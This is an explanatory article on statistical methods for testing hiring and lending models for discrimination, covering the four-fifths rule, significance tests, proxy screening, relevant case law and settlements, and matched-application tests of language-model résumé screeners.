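The four-fifths rule began as a way to limit investigations. After Congress banned job discrimination in 1964, employers kept using pre-employment tests, and several federal agencies issued different guidelines on them. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) describes how the joint Guidelines of 1978 replaced these with a single position. Only a test with an adverse impact needed a validity study, which was technical and expensive, so the agencies had to decide what counted as an adverse impact. They chose four-fifths as the threshold for their own enforcement and said it was not meant for resolving individual complaints.

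The text the EEOC (1978) adopted contains exceptions that software tends to leave out. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. A tool can calculate significance, but it can account for a recruiting drive only if someone enters that information.

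Statisticians objected early to the four-fifths rule. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that it could produce large errors, both flagging fair procedures and missing unfair ones. Simulations by Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, also produced frequent false alarms. Much of the problem comes from small samples. If 50 men and 50 women apply and everyone has a 30% chance of selection, one sex's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in more than four out of ten hiring rounds.

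### Testing whether the gap could be luck

The usual check is the pooled two-sample z-test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used it on real decisions by a hiring vendor's models. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, then:

r = total selected in both groups ÷ total applicants in both groups

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

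The denominator is the typical gap that luck would produce if everyone had the same chance, r, of selection. A z of 1.96 means that luck would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time, and this percentage is called the p-value. Some tools report a chi-squared test instead, which gives the same answer for two groups because its statistic is z squared. A model usually gives the same applicant the same score every time, so the luck is in who happened to apply.

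The z-test relies on an approximation that fails when counts are small. Fisher's exact test doesn't use that approximation. It holds the size of each group and the total number selected fixed, then adds up the probabilities of all splits of the selections that are no more likely than the actual one. If an employer selects 7 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, z is 2.2, which looks significant, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 7%. Analysts commonly use Fisher's test when any expected count is below 5. In this example, equal selection rates would give each sex 4.5 of the nine selections.

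Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, even though 3 to 2 is the most even split of five jobs between two groups. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the men's rate would have been less than four-fifths of the women's.

### Three lenders

The three invented lenders below show how the ratio and the z-test can agree or disagree.

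| Lender | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Impact ratio | z | Flagged by | Extra group 2 approvals needed for equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional bank | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 0.75 | 2.1 | Both | 15 |
| Credit union | 150 of 500 (30%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | 0.73 | 1.6 | Ratio only | 8 |
| Card issuer | 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 0.95 | 13 | z-test only | 500 |

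For the regional bank, r is 345 ÷ 1,200, or 0.2875. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of √(0.2875 × 0.7125 × 0.006), or 0.035. The observed gap of 0.075 is 2.1 times as large.

The credit union has a lower ratio than the bank but half as many applicants, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Two more approvals in group 2 would have brought the credit union's ratio to 0.80. The reviewer should collect more data before concluding either way, since a sample this small could also hide a real disparity.

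The card issuer passes the four-fifths rule easily, but its denial rates are 5% and 10%, so people in group 2 are twice as likely to be turned down. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap (z = 13), which affects far more people than the gaps at the other two lenders combined. The regional bank fails the rule because its approval rates are 30% and 22.5%, a ratio of 75%, but its denial rates of 70% and 77.5% have a ratio of 90%. A tool should print approval and denial rates side by side, because the ratio depends heavily on which it uses.

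Raghavan and Kim make a related point, that a selective employer can fail the four-fifths rule over a small difference in hiring rates. A firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. A firm that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points and the first firm's is 0.5.

In a z-test with 100,000 applicants in each group and approval rates near 50%, a gap of less than half a percentage point can be statistically significant. For a big lender, significance mostly reflects the number of applicants, so the reviewer also needs to measure the size of the gap.

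### Scores and prices

Approval is a yes or a no, but a credit score or an interest rate can take many values. For these, tools report the standardized mean difference:

standardized mean difference = (average for group 1 − average for group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the average. If one group pays an average interest rate of 14.0%, another pays 15.2%, and the standard deviation is 4 points, the standardized difference is 1.2 divided by 4, or 0.3. By a convention from psychology, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels have no legal force. A reviewer should also see the gap in dollars, here about $120 a year on a $10,000 balance. Prices exist only for people the lender approved, so a price comparison can look fair even if the lender rejected other applicants unfairly.

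### The cut-off and the comparison group

The standardized difference does not depend on the cut-off, but the impact ratio does. In the table below, both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80. Group A averages 660 and group B averages 620, so the standardized difference is 0.5.

| Cut-off | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 93% | 84% | 0.90 |
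| 580 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 620 | 69% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 700 | 31% | 16% | 0.51 |

The bank with the personal-loan model uses a cut-off of 620 and would fail the four-fifths rule. With a cut-off of 580, it would pass using the same model but take on riskier borrowers. If the bank raises the cut-off in a recession, an earlier passing result no longer applies. The tool should therefore run the comparison at every cut-off the bank could plausibly use.

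Some employers have no cut-off score and interview applicants in ranked order until they fill the job. Raghavan and Kim point out that a pass rate at an arbitrary threshold doesn't describe this process. For these employers, it makes more sense to compare each group's share of the top 10, 50 and 100 places with its share of applicants.

The ratio also depends on the comparison group. The Guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest rate, while lenders often use white applicants as a fixed reference. If a lender approves 66% of Asian applicants, 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants, the Black-white ratio is 0.85 but the Black-Asian ratio is 0.77. A fixed reference also gives more stable results when the group with the highest rate is tiny. If the model approves seven of the eight applicants in that group, the Guidelines' method compares every other group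 with an 88% rate, and Fisher's test should show how little evidence a comparison with eight applicants provides.

### Stages, jobs and products

Ratios multiply from one stage to the next. An employer with a résumé screener, an online test and an interview could have an acceptable-looking ratio of 0.90 at each stage but only 0.73 overall. Another employer's screener could have a ratio of 0.70, followed by an interview where the same group does better and the ratio is 1.2, which makes the overall ratio 0.84. The agencies that wrote the Guidelines would usually have taken no action against the second employer, because they looked first at the "bottom line" of the whole process. But the Supreme Court rejected this defense in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), holding that people screened out at one stage can sue even if the final numbers balance. An employer should therefore test both the screener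 by itself and the complete process.

Combining jobs can hide a gap or even reverse it. In this invented example, a company uses one screener for two kinds of work:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Head office | 90 of 300 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.18 |

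Women can have a lower selection rate than men in each job but a higher rate when the jobs are pooled, if most of the women applied for the job that is easier to get. Pooling hid disparities in real decisions at the hiring vendor pymetrics, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Lenders can make the same mistake if they combine credit cards with personal loans.

Sometimes a tool has to pool data because one year or one branch has too few applicants. In such cases, the Guidelines allow the agencies to look at a longer period or at results from similar use elsewhere. The pooled observations should still be independent. If a customer applies four times in a year, counting each application separately makes the result look more certain than it is.

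### Many groups at once

A tool that runs 20 independent tests on a model with no disparities has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduces this problem. For m tests, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m, and so on. It then flags every result up to the last one that is at or below its limit. With five p-values of 0.4%, 1.8%, 3.5%, 4.2% and 30%, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The correction flags the first two results, while an uncorrected test would flag four.

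In the pymetrics data, the correction lowered the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The uncorrected figure is still useful because a rejected applicant's lawyer will test only the job and group in the lawsuit.

Comparing the best-treated group with the worst-treated one also exaggerates differences, because each group's rank may be partly due to chance. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *AgentFairBench* that if six groups have identical true scores and normally distributed noise, the average gap between the highest and lowest is 2.25 times the average difference between two groups. In an earlier draft, they had divided a six-group gap by the difference between two repeat runs and interpreted the result, about 2.4, as a substantial disparity. A tool that always compares against the group with the highest selection rate also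 exaggerates differences, but less.

Testing race and sex separately can miss a gap that affects people who share both characteristics. In this example, each of four groups has 100 applicants:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 56 | 58% |
| Black | 55 | 42 | 48.5% |
| Both races | 57.5% | 49% | |

The impact ratio is 0.84 by race and 0.85 by sex, and neither gap is statistically significant. Yet Black women are selected at 0.70 times the rate for white men (z = 2.5). The Guidelines ask employers to keep records by sex and by race, but not for each combination of the two. Testing combinations means smaller groups and more tests, so some gaps will be hard to confirm, but a tool cannot find these gaps without testing for them.

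### New York City's formula for scored tools

The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out the calculations for the city's yearly bias audit. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the federal Guidelines. Because this formula is in the city's own rules, it would still apply if the EEOC withdrew its copy of the Guidelines.

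Many tools only produce a score. For these, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate" for each group. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) quotes the rules' definition of this rate as the share of the group scoring "above the sample's median score". A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

If the two groups in the cut-off table, which average 660 and 620, have equal numbers of applicants, the median score is 640. About 60% of group A and 40% of group B score above it, giving an impact ratio of 0.67. The ratio of the employer's actual selection rates could be 0.90 if it rejects only the lowest scores, or 0.51 if it accepts only people above 700. The city's formula gives 0.67 in both cases.

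Using the median lets an auditor compare tools without knowing how each employer uses them, and it prevents an employer from choosing a convenient cut-off for the audit. But two groups could have equal shares above the median while one holds nearly every place in the top 5%, the candidates who get interviews. An employer should therefore also run the calculation at the cut-off it uses in practice. The city requires the employer to obtain the audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but it sets no minimum ratio.

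### What courts use instead

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists have turned one agency guideline into a definition of unlawful discrimination. That definition omits the guideline's limits to employment and federal enforcement, and it uses the majority group as the comparison instead of the group with the highest rate. Of the seven fairness toolkits they surveyed, six suggested an 80% threshold. One described it as a legal requirement, and another, FairPlay's mortgage monitor, was aimed at lenders, although the rule was written for employment. Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but they found a data scientist who took the 80% from AI Fairness 360's documentation and applied it anyway.

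Courts usually ask for statistical significance, and many accept a difference of about two standard deviations (a z of about 2). A ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates can support a claim but isn't required, and a plaintiff who shows one may still lose, especially if the sample is small.

The First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) resembles the card issuer's situation. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white officers and cadets. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, so the ratio was 0.99. The trial judge relied on pass rates and ruled for the city. Califano and Kappelman (2012) report that the judge considered failure rates irrelevant because the four-fifths rule concerns selection.

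The First Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that ruling. The gap was more than seven standard deviations from what equal treatment would predict, and the court held that a ratio above 0.8 could not negate that evidence. To show why, the judges imagined a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 Black officers and no white ones. The department passes the four-fifths rule because 82% of the Black officers and all of the white officers keep their jobs. If the rule were applied to firings instead, the department would fail even if it fired only one Black officer and no white officers.

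The court also decided that a plaintiff doesn't have to show that a gap is large enough to matter. The judges recognized that tiny gaps are unlikely to reflect hidden intent and that trying to remove them may do no good. But they knew of no accepted measure of "large enough", and they worried that everyone would use their own standard. Other courts may disagree. In a 1991 case, the appeals court in New York found no disparate impact where the difference was statistically significant but limited in size.

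Even the First Circuit thought the four-fifths rule had "some practical utility" for guiding agencies and for employers that don't want to do a fuller analysis. Employers have less need for it now that software can run a z-test with almost no effort. A better reason to keep the ratio is that nearly every gap in a large bank's data is statistically significant, so reviewers need another way to decide which to investigate first. Sorting gaps by the ratio is reasonable, as long as nobody treats 0.8 as a pass mark.

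The ratio of selection rates between groups becomes less informative when developers adjust a model until it passes. Raghavan and Kim describe firms that test a model, remove the inputs contributing to a gap between groups, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. A ratio of 0.81 on that model mostly shows where the developers stopped, and they may never have found out why the gap existed.

### Error rates and calibration

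Fairness toolkits also report whether a model makes mistakes equally often for each group, and whether it is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score repay at the same rate regardless of group. Data scientists often prefer these measures because they account for who would have repaid, which the first step of a disparate impact case usually does not do.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants from each of two groups, 80 from group A and 60 from group B would repay a loan. A model that approves exactly those people makes no errors and is perfectly calibrated, but its impact ratio is 0.75, so a tool that reported only approval rates would flag it. Another model approves 60 people from each group, all of whom would repay. Its impact ratio is 1.0, but a tool that reported only error rates would flag it because it turns down a quarter of the group A applicants who would repay and none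 of those in group B.

Boston argued before the First Circuit that its hair test was accurate. The court replied that accuracy might help the city justify the test but had no bearing on whether the results differed by race. Calibration and error rates can therefore help a lender defend a disparity, or help an applicant attack that defense, but they cannot show that there is no disparity. According to Watkins and colleagues, the toolkit Aequitas also applied the four-fifths rule's range of 0.8 to 1.25 to false positive rates, although no agency wrote the rule for error rates.

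A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can calculate error rates only for past borrowers or with estimated outcomes. If two groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model cannot be calibrated for both and also have equal rates of both kinds of error, so someone has to choose which measure to give up. The term "false positive" can also cause confusion. In a model that predicts default, it means a good borrower whom the lender turns away, while in a hiring model it usually means a poor candidate whom the employer selects.

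The Justice Department's June opinion would require a plaintiff to rule out differences in qualifications at the first step. A tool would then have to compare applicants with similar qualifications as well as whole groups. For the personal-loan model, someone would have to decide whether months at the current address counts as a qualification or as part of the disparity.

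## Screening inputs for proxies

The personal-loan model never receives an applicant's race, but its other inputs may carry much of the same information. In a segregated city, for example, ZIP code predicts race well. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains why deleting the protected characteristic doesn't solve the problem. If repayment differs between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference through whatever inputs correlate with group membership. Comparing approval rates can reveal a gap, but a checking tool has to examine the inputs to find its source.

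### Single inputs and combinations

Some inputs are proxies by themselves, such as a form entry of "husband", which reveals that the person is a man. Other inputs reveal the group only in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Suppose 300 men and 200 women among a firm's job applicants attended the school, and half of all applicants over 40 are men. Knowing only that an applicant attended the school, or only that the applicant is over 40, reveals little about their sex. But if the school admitted only boys until 20 years ago, every applicant over 40 who went there is a man, and a résumé screener that receives both age and school can identify those men with certainty.

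Proxy capacity, which is how well someone could work out an applicant's group from an input, differs from proxy use, which is whether the model relies on that information. A photograph shows skin color, for example, but a model that processes photographs may not base its score on skin color. Most screening methods measure capacity because this requires only the applicants' data, not the model.

### Review by hand

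Screening usually starts with a person reading the list of inputs. A regulator told Black and colleagues that some lenders sort them into red (banned), yellow (needs analysis) and green (clearly related to credit). For the personal-loan model, a reviewer might mark missed payments green and months at the current address yellow, and would mark ZIP code red if someone proposed adding it.

Reviewers can catch obvious proxies by hand, such as attendance at a women's college, without any demographic data, but they miss links they don't expect. For example, the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found correlations above 0.2 between department-store accounts and sex, which few reviewers would guess. Reviewers also can't consider every combination, since 30 inputs form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

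### Correlation and mutual information

Correlation, ignoring its direction, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). The Federal Reserve Board calculated it for 312 inputs from credit files. Most had little or no correlation with race, and none of the inputs in the Board's own scoring model had a correlation above 0.1. Several inputs that reflect the length of a person's credit history were strongly correlated with age.

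A low correlation can hide a strong proxy. If one group holds most of the middle values of an input and few of the low or high ones, the correlation may be close to zero. Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't assume a straight line, and it also works for categories:

I(X; Z) = sum over all x and z of P(x, z) × log[P(x, z) ÷ (P(x) × P(z))]

Here X is the input, Z is the group, and P(x, z) is the share of people who have both input value x and group value z. The result is 0 if the input carries no information about the group. According to Weerts and colleagues, a score of 1 means the input and the group are interchangeable.

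One test used mutual information to look for proxies for sex in Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 census. The best candidate was a person's relationship to the householder, with a modest score of 0.271. But 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were women. The score was modest because mutual information averages over everyone, including people listed as "not in family" or "own child", categories that reveal little about sex. A tool should therefore print the counts for each value as well as the score.

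### Predicting the group from all the inputs

To find combinations of inputs that act as a proxy, a tool can train a second model to predict group membership from the lending model's inputs. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the lender, so that it can find the same kinds of patterns. A common measure of how well the second model predicts is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random group member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

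A high AUC shows that the inputs jointly reveal the group, but not which inputs are responsible or whether the lending model uses the information. A moderate AUC is hard to interpret because it could come from many slightly revealing inputs or from a small set of applicants whose group can be predicted with certainty. If the lender estimated race with BISG and the inputs include location, the test is also partly circular, because the model predicting race will relearn some of the BISG formula.

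A tool can instead search for the specific combinations of input values that reveal a group, but this search produces many false alarms. If the tool divides each of 30 inputs into ten ranges and checks every pair of inputs, it tests 43,500 combinations. At the 5% level, it would flag about 2,200 of them by chance.

### Removing an input

Another method is to retrain the model without one input and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. Lenders also do this when they look for a fairer model. The Federal Reserve Board did it for each input in its scoring model, which ranked borrowers from 0 to 100. Black borrowers scored 28.3 points lower on average than non-Hispanic white borrowers, but removing any single input typically changed a group's average by 1 point or less, because the remaining inputs carried much of the same information.

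The main exception was the average age of a person's credit accounts. Among people without serious credit problems on file, removing it raised the average score of those under 30 by 5.4 points and recent immigrants' average score by 6.7 points.

An input can be a proxy for race even if removing it changes the results only slightly, because another input may carry the same information and take its place. Removing related inputs together helps, but someone has to decide which ones are related.

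A quicker check leaves the model as it is, changes one input for each applicant and records how the score moves. This measures proxy use directly, but it can miss effects that pass through other inputs. Weerts and colleagues describe a screener for programming jobs that gives almost no weight to an applicant's college major but a lot to years of programming experience. Computer science students start programming earlier, so their major affects the score through their experience, but changing only the major would hardly move it.

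### The distributional proxy test

Sharma (2026) proposes a test that looks for an input's most revealing values instead of averaging over all of them. The tool first divides the input into regions. Each category is its own region, and a numeric input might have ten regions with equal numbers of people. The tool then calculates the group's share of the people in each region, and flags the input if the share in any region is at least

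T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that the lender chooses to require. B compares how common the region's values are in the group with how common they are outside it. At B = 19, they must be 19 times as common in the group.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of membership by B. If a group makes up half the applicants, the odds are 1 to 1, and a B of 19 raises them to 19 to 1, a share of 0.95. For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, the same B raises the odds from about 0.03 to 0.59, a share of 0.37. A flat threshold of 0.95 would require a B of about 614 for the smaller group, so the tool would almost never find a proxy for it.

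Suppose 20% of the bank's 10,000 personal-loan applicants are Black, and the tool sorts everyone into ten equal bins by months at the current address. The bin with the shortest stays has 380 Black applicants out of 1,000, a share of 0.38, which corresponds to evidence of about 2.5. With B = 19, the threshold is 0.83 and the input passes, but with B = 2, the threshold is 0.33 and the tool flags it. The statistics don't determine which B is right. Sharma suggests calculating the evidence in inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, and using it as a reference point.

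The tool should compare the threshold with a lower confidence limit, because the highest of several shares is partly due to chance. If 25 of 30 people in a region belong to the group, the share is 83% but Sharma's lower limit is 70%. The threshold also has to be lowered when race is estimated. If the estimator gives every group member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a region with a true share of 0.95 appears to have a share of 0.86. Lowering the threshold to correct for this assumes that errors in estimated race are unrelated to the input, so it doesn't work for ZIP code, because BISG uses the address to estimate race.

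The table compares the test with older measures on 10,000 artificial records. The group made up 20% of the records, and each input carried evidence of 19.

| Artificial input | Highest group share | Correlation | Mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises steadily with the value | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.204 | 0.91 |
| Group concentrated in one middle range | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.52 |
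| Rare yes-or-no value (1% of records) | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.51 |

Correlation and AUC nearly missed the middle range, and mutual information nearly missed the rare value. The new statistic was similar for all three inputs. But each of its averages fell below the threshold of 0.83, so an input that carries exactly the chosen strength of evidence may often go undetected. The artificial data also favored the test, because the middle range filled exactly one of the ten bins. If it had been split evenly between two bins, the group's share in each would have been about 48%, and the evidence would have appeared to have a strength of less than 4 instead of 19. Overlapping bins would fix this but require many more comparisons.

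On the Adult data, with B = 19, the test flagged "husband", "wife", work in private households (94% women) and more than a dozen native countries. Of the 106 people from Jamaica, 92.5% were Black, although the mutual information for that value was only 0.004. The test also flagged the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other" race, although about 80% of the 103 people from there belonged to a different category. For a racial category this small, a flag means that the odds of membership rose sharply, even if most people with the value are not members. For white people, the threshold was 0.991, and the test flagged nothing.

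Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on parts of the method. The experiments used only artificial and census data, so they don't show how many inputs the test would flag in a real lending model, or how many of those would worry a lawyer.

### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

Lenders typically delete an input that turns out to be a proxy, which makes the model less accurate. Sharma proposes altering it instead. The simplest version is a cap. If very long credit histories reveal that an applicant is older, the lender can treat every history above a certain length as equal. The general version is:

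adjusted value = original value + correction

A separate model calculates the correction from the applicant's other inputs. In training, it learns to lower the highest group share while keeping the corrections small. It needs data on group membership during training but not when someone applies.

On artificial data, the adjustment lowered the highest group share by 35% to 72%. When the input was both a proxy and a useful predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting the input would have lost. A second experiment used California census data to predict income, and the lowest levels of education were a proxy for the category "some other race". Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887, and the adjusted versions made by a neural network mostly avoided 51% to 89% of that drop. However, this experiment used B = 3. With B = 19, the threshold would have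 been 0.72, and education, at 0.29, would have passed without adjustment.

A more basic weakness of the adjustment is that the lending model also receives the inputs that determine the correction. A flexible enough model can subtract the correction and recover the original value, so the inputs together reveal as much as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with single inputs, and doesn't claim that an adjusted input complies with discrimination law.

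### Why a strong proxy can be lawful

Credit scores differ substantially by race, yet lenders and regulators accept them because they predict repayment. *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, by the Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), likewise treats an input as a proxy only if it predicts repayment by "acting as a surrogate for group membership" and does not predict it within any group. The paper calls this effect "disparate impact", a narrower use of the term than the legal one.

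In the invented example below, two groups have 1,000 borrowers each. For each of the two inputs, 200 borrowers in group A and 800 in group B answer "yes".

| Default rate | Group A, yes | Group A, no | Group B, yes | Group B, no | Everyone, yes | Everyone, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a certain store's card | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| Missed a payment last year | 13% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 13% | 7% |

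Both inputs predict default equally well in the combined data and have the same correlation with group membership. Sharma's test also gives them the same result, because it doesn't use repayment data. Within each group, though, a missed payment still predicts default and the store card doesn't, so only the store card is a proxy under the economists' definition.

The Federal Reserve Board applied this idea to its whole scoring model. It re-estimated the weights using only white borrowers, then using all borrowers with a separate baseline for each race, which it left out when calculating scores. In both versions, the average score of Black borrowers rose by only 0.1 point, so the inputs were not meaningful proxies for race. It also found a small effect for age. People aged 62 or older scored about 1.5 points lower in the original model than in an age-neutral one, largely because of how the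 original weighted the average age of accounts. The study covered only inputs from credit files, so its result on race doesn't extend to other data, such as the college an applicant attended.

Sharma objects that this definition depends on the outcome, so the same input could be a proxy in one model and not in another. Under the definition, an input with predictive power of its own is also not a proxy, however clearly it reveals the group. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make group share a better legal test, since a lender that removed every input related to race would lose much of its information about repayment.

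For a hiring model, the corresponding question is whether the input relates to the job. Weerts and colleagues describe a screener that uses the vocabulary in application letters to predict qualifications. If education affects both vocabulary and religious belief, the screener may disadvantage religious applicants, even though vocabulary helps predict qualifications because it reflects education, not religion. A tool could detect the disadvantage, but the employer would need a validity study to show that vocabulary matters for the work.

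### How the law treats intent and the strength of the link

Under European law, by contrast, direct discrimination can occur without intent, as Weerts and colleagues explain, and the firm generally can't justify it by showing that the input is useful. But the input must have an "inextricable link" to the protected characteristic and a significant influence on the result. British courts have required that everyone the rule disadvantages belong to the protected group. Their standard example is a swimming pool that gave free entry to people of state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so only men aged 60 to 64 had to pay because of their sex.

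The EU's Court of Justice is less strict, but a strong statistical association is probably still not enough. The court has held that country of birth can't by itself establish ethnic origin, so many of the countries that Sharma's test flagged would probably fall outside this doctrine. A firm might still have to justify using them under the rules on indirect discrimination.

In the United States, a lender's reason for choosing an input matters more, because the CFPB's current Regulation B bars a neutral input only if the lender deliberately uses it as a proxy. Screening can still alert a lender to inputs it needs to explain. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau has signaled that lenders may continue proxy analysis for their own compliance.

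Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, argues that American law has no clear test for proxies and proposes comparing models by their total proxy power. Under this approach, a lender choosing between two models that predict repayment equally well should prefer the one that doesn't use ZIP codes. If the models differ in accuracy, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop limits over time.

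### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case that partly concerned its use of the cohort default rate, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). This federal figure measures the average rate of loan defaults at a particular college, and Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included it until September 2017. The state alleged that its use led to worse approval rates and loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants.

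The input makes an applicant's assessment depend partly on whether other people from the same college repaid their loans. It may still predict repayment, and a lender could check this by comparing borrowers of the same race who attended colleges with high and low default rates. But *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that Earnest had no firm procedures for determining whether its chosen variables predicted default or ability to repay, and that it never tested its models for disparate impact.

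Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation. The settlement contains no approval rates or correlations, and no court ruled on the claims, so other lenders can't use it to determine how strong a proxy must be to be unlawful. Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. It must also drop its rule of automatically rejecting non-citizens without a green card, which the state said risked worse outcomes for applicants of some national origins.

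The state relied on both ECOA and its own consumer protection law. The change to Regulation B makes a similar ECOA claim harder to bring but does not affect state disparate impact law (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

Earnest's policies required written certification to its compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the officer never received any. A lender that completes such a certificate when it adopts an input can record why it chose the input and the evidence that the input predicts repayment within each group. A tool cannot reconstruct either from the model alone.

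## Testing with matched applications that differ only in group signals

Input screening needs a list of inputs, which a language model that reads résumés doesn't have. Its output may depend on any wording in the résumé, including a name, a club membership or a turn of phrase. A tool can instead change one of these details, keep the rest of the application the same and test whether the result changes.

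Economists developed this matched-application test to study human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported sending invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

### Running the test

For a résumé screener, the test has five steps:

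1. Take a résumé and remove anything that signals the candidate's group.
2. Make two copies that differ in one signal, such as the name, pronouns, a club or a school.
3. Give the model each copy separately, with the instructions the employer will really use.
4. Record the score and the decision for each copy.
5. Repeat with hundreds or thousands of résumés and compare the results.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models on real job postings, giving each model 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, made the same decision for both candidates in 94% of pairs. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in advancement rates is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

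McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a gap. It uses only the pairs with different decisions, where b is the number that favor one group and c the number that favor the other:

statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here the statistic is 186, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Language models can also give different answers to the same application. The main model in AgentFairBench, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, returned a different score on about two-thirds of repeated identical requests. A tool should submit each copy several times, or it may count random variation as an effect of the name.

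### What a gap means in law

Both candidates in a pair have the same qualifications, so a consistent gap in their results shows that the model reacts to the group signal. This makes the test relevant to disparate treatment. The gap doesn't show that the employer intended the reaction or knew about it, but an employer that launched the screener after seeing the gap would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

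The test can miss disparate impact completely. Suppose a screener marks down applicants for gaps in employment, and more women than men have such gaps. Changing "Emily" to "Greg" leaves the gap in place, so both copies get the same low score. The screener passes the matched test, but its impact ratio may be well below 0.8.

Changing the applicant's name would test nothing in the bank's personal-loan model, because the model never receives the name. The test is more useful when a language model reads the whole loan file. The bank doesn't need to know or estimate any real applicant's race for this test, because the tester chooses the signal.

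### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench from 48 invented profiles: 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. The profiles contain no names, pronouns, ages or locations. The benchmark presents each profile under six different names, chosen to signal a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Many profiles are borderline cases, where a small change in score is most likely to change the decision.

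The benchmark measures how often a change of name reverses a decision and how far the scores spread. For loans it also records an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5, since a lender could approve two groups equally often but charge one of them more. One version of the prompt lets the model include a request for more information, such as a reference check, in its output. If reference requests were more common for Black candidates, they would face an extra requirement even with equal approval rates. However, the test never supplies the requested information, so the model's decision is made without it.

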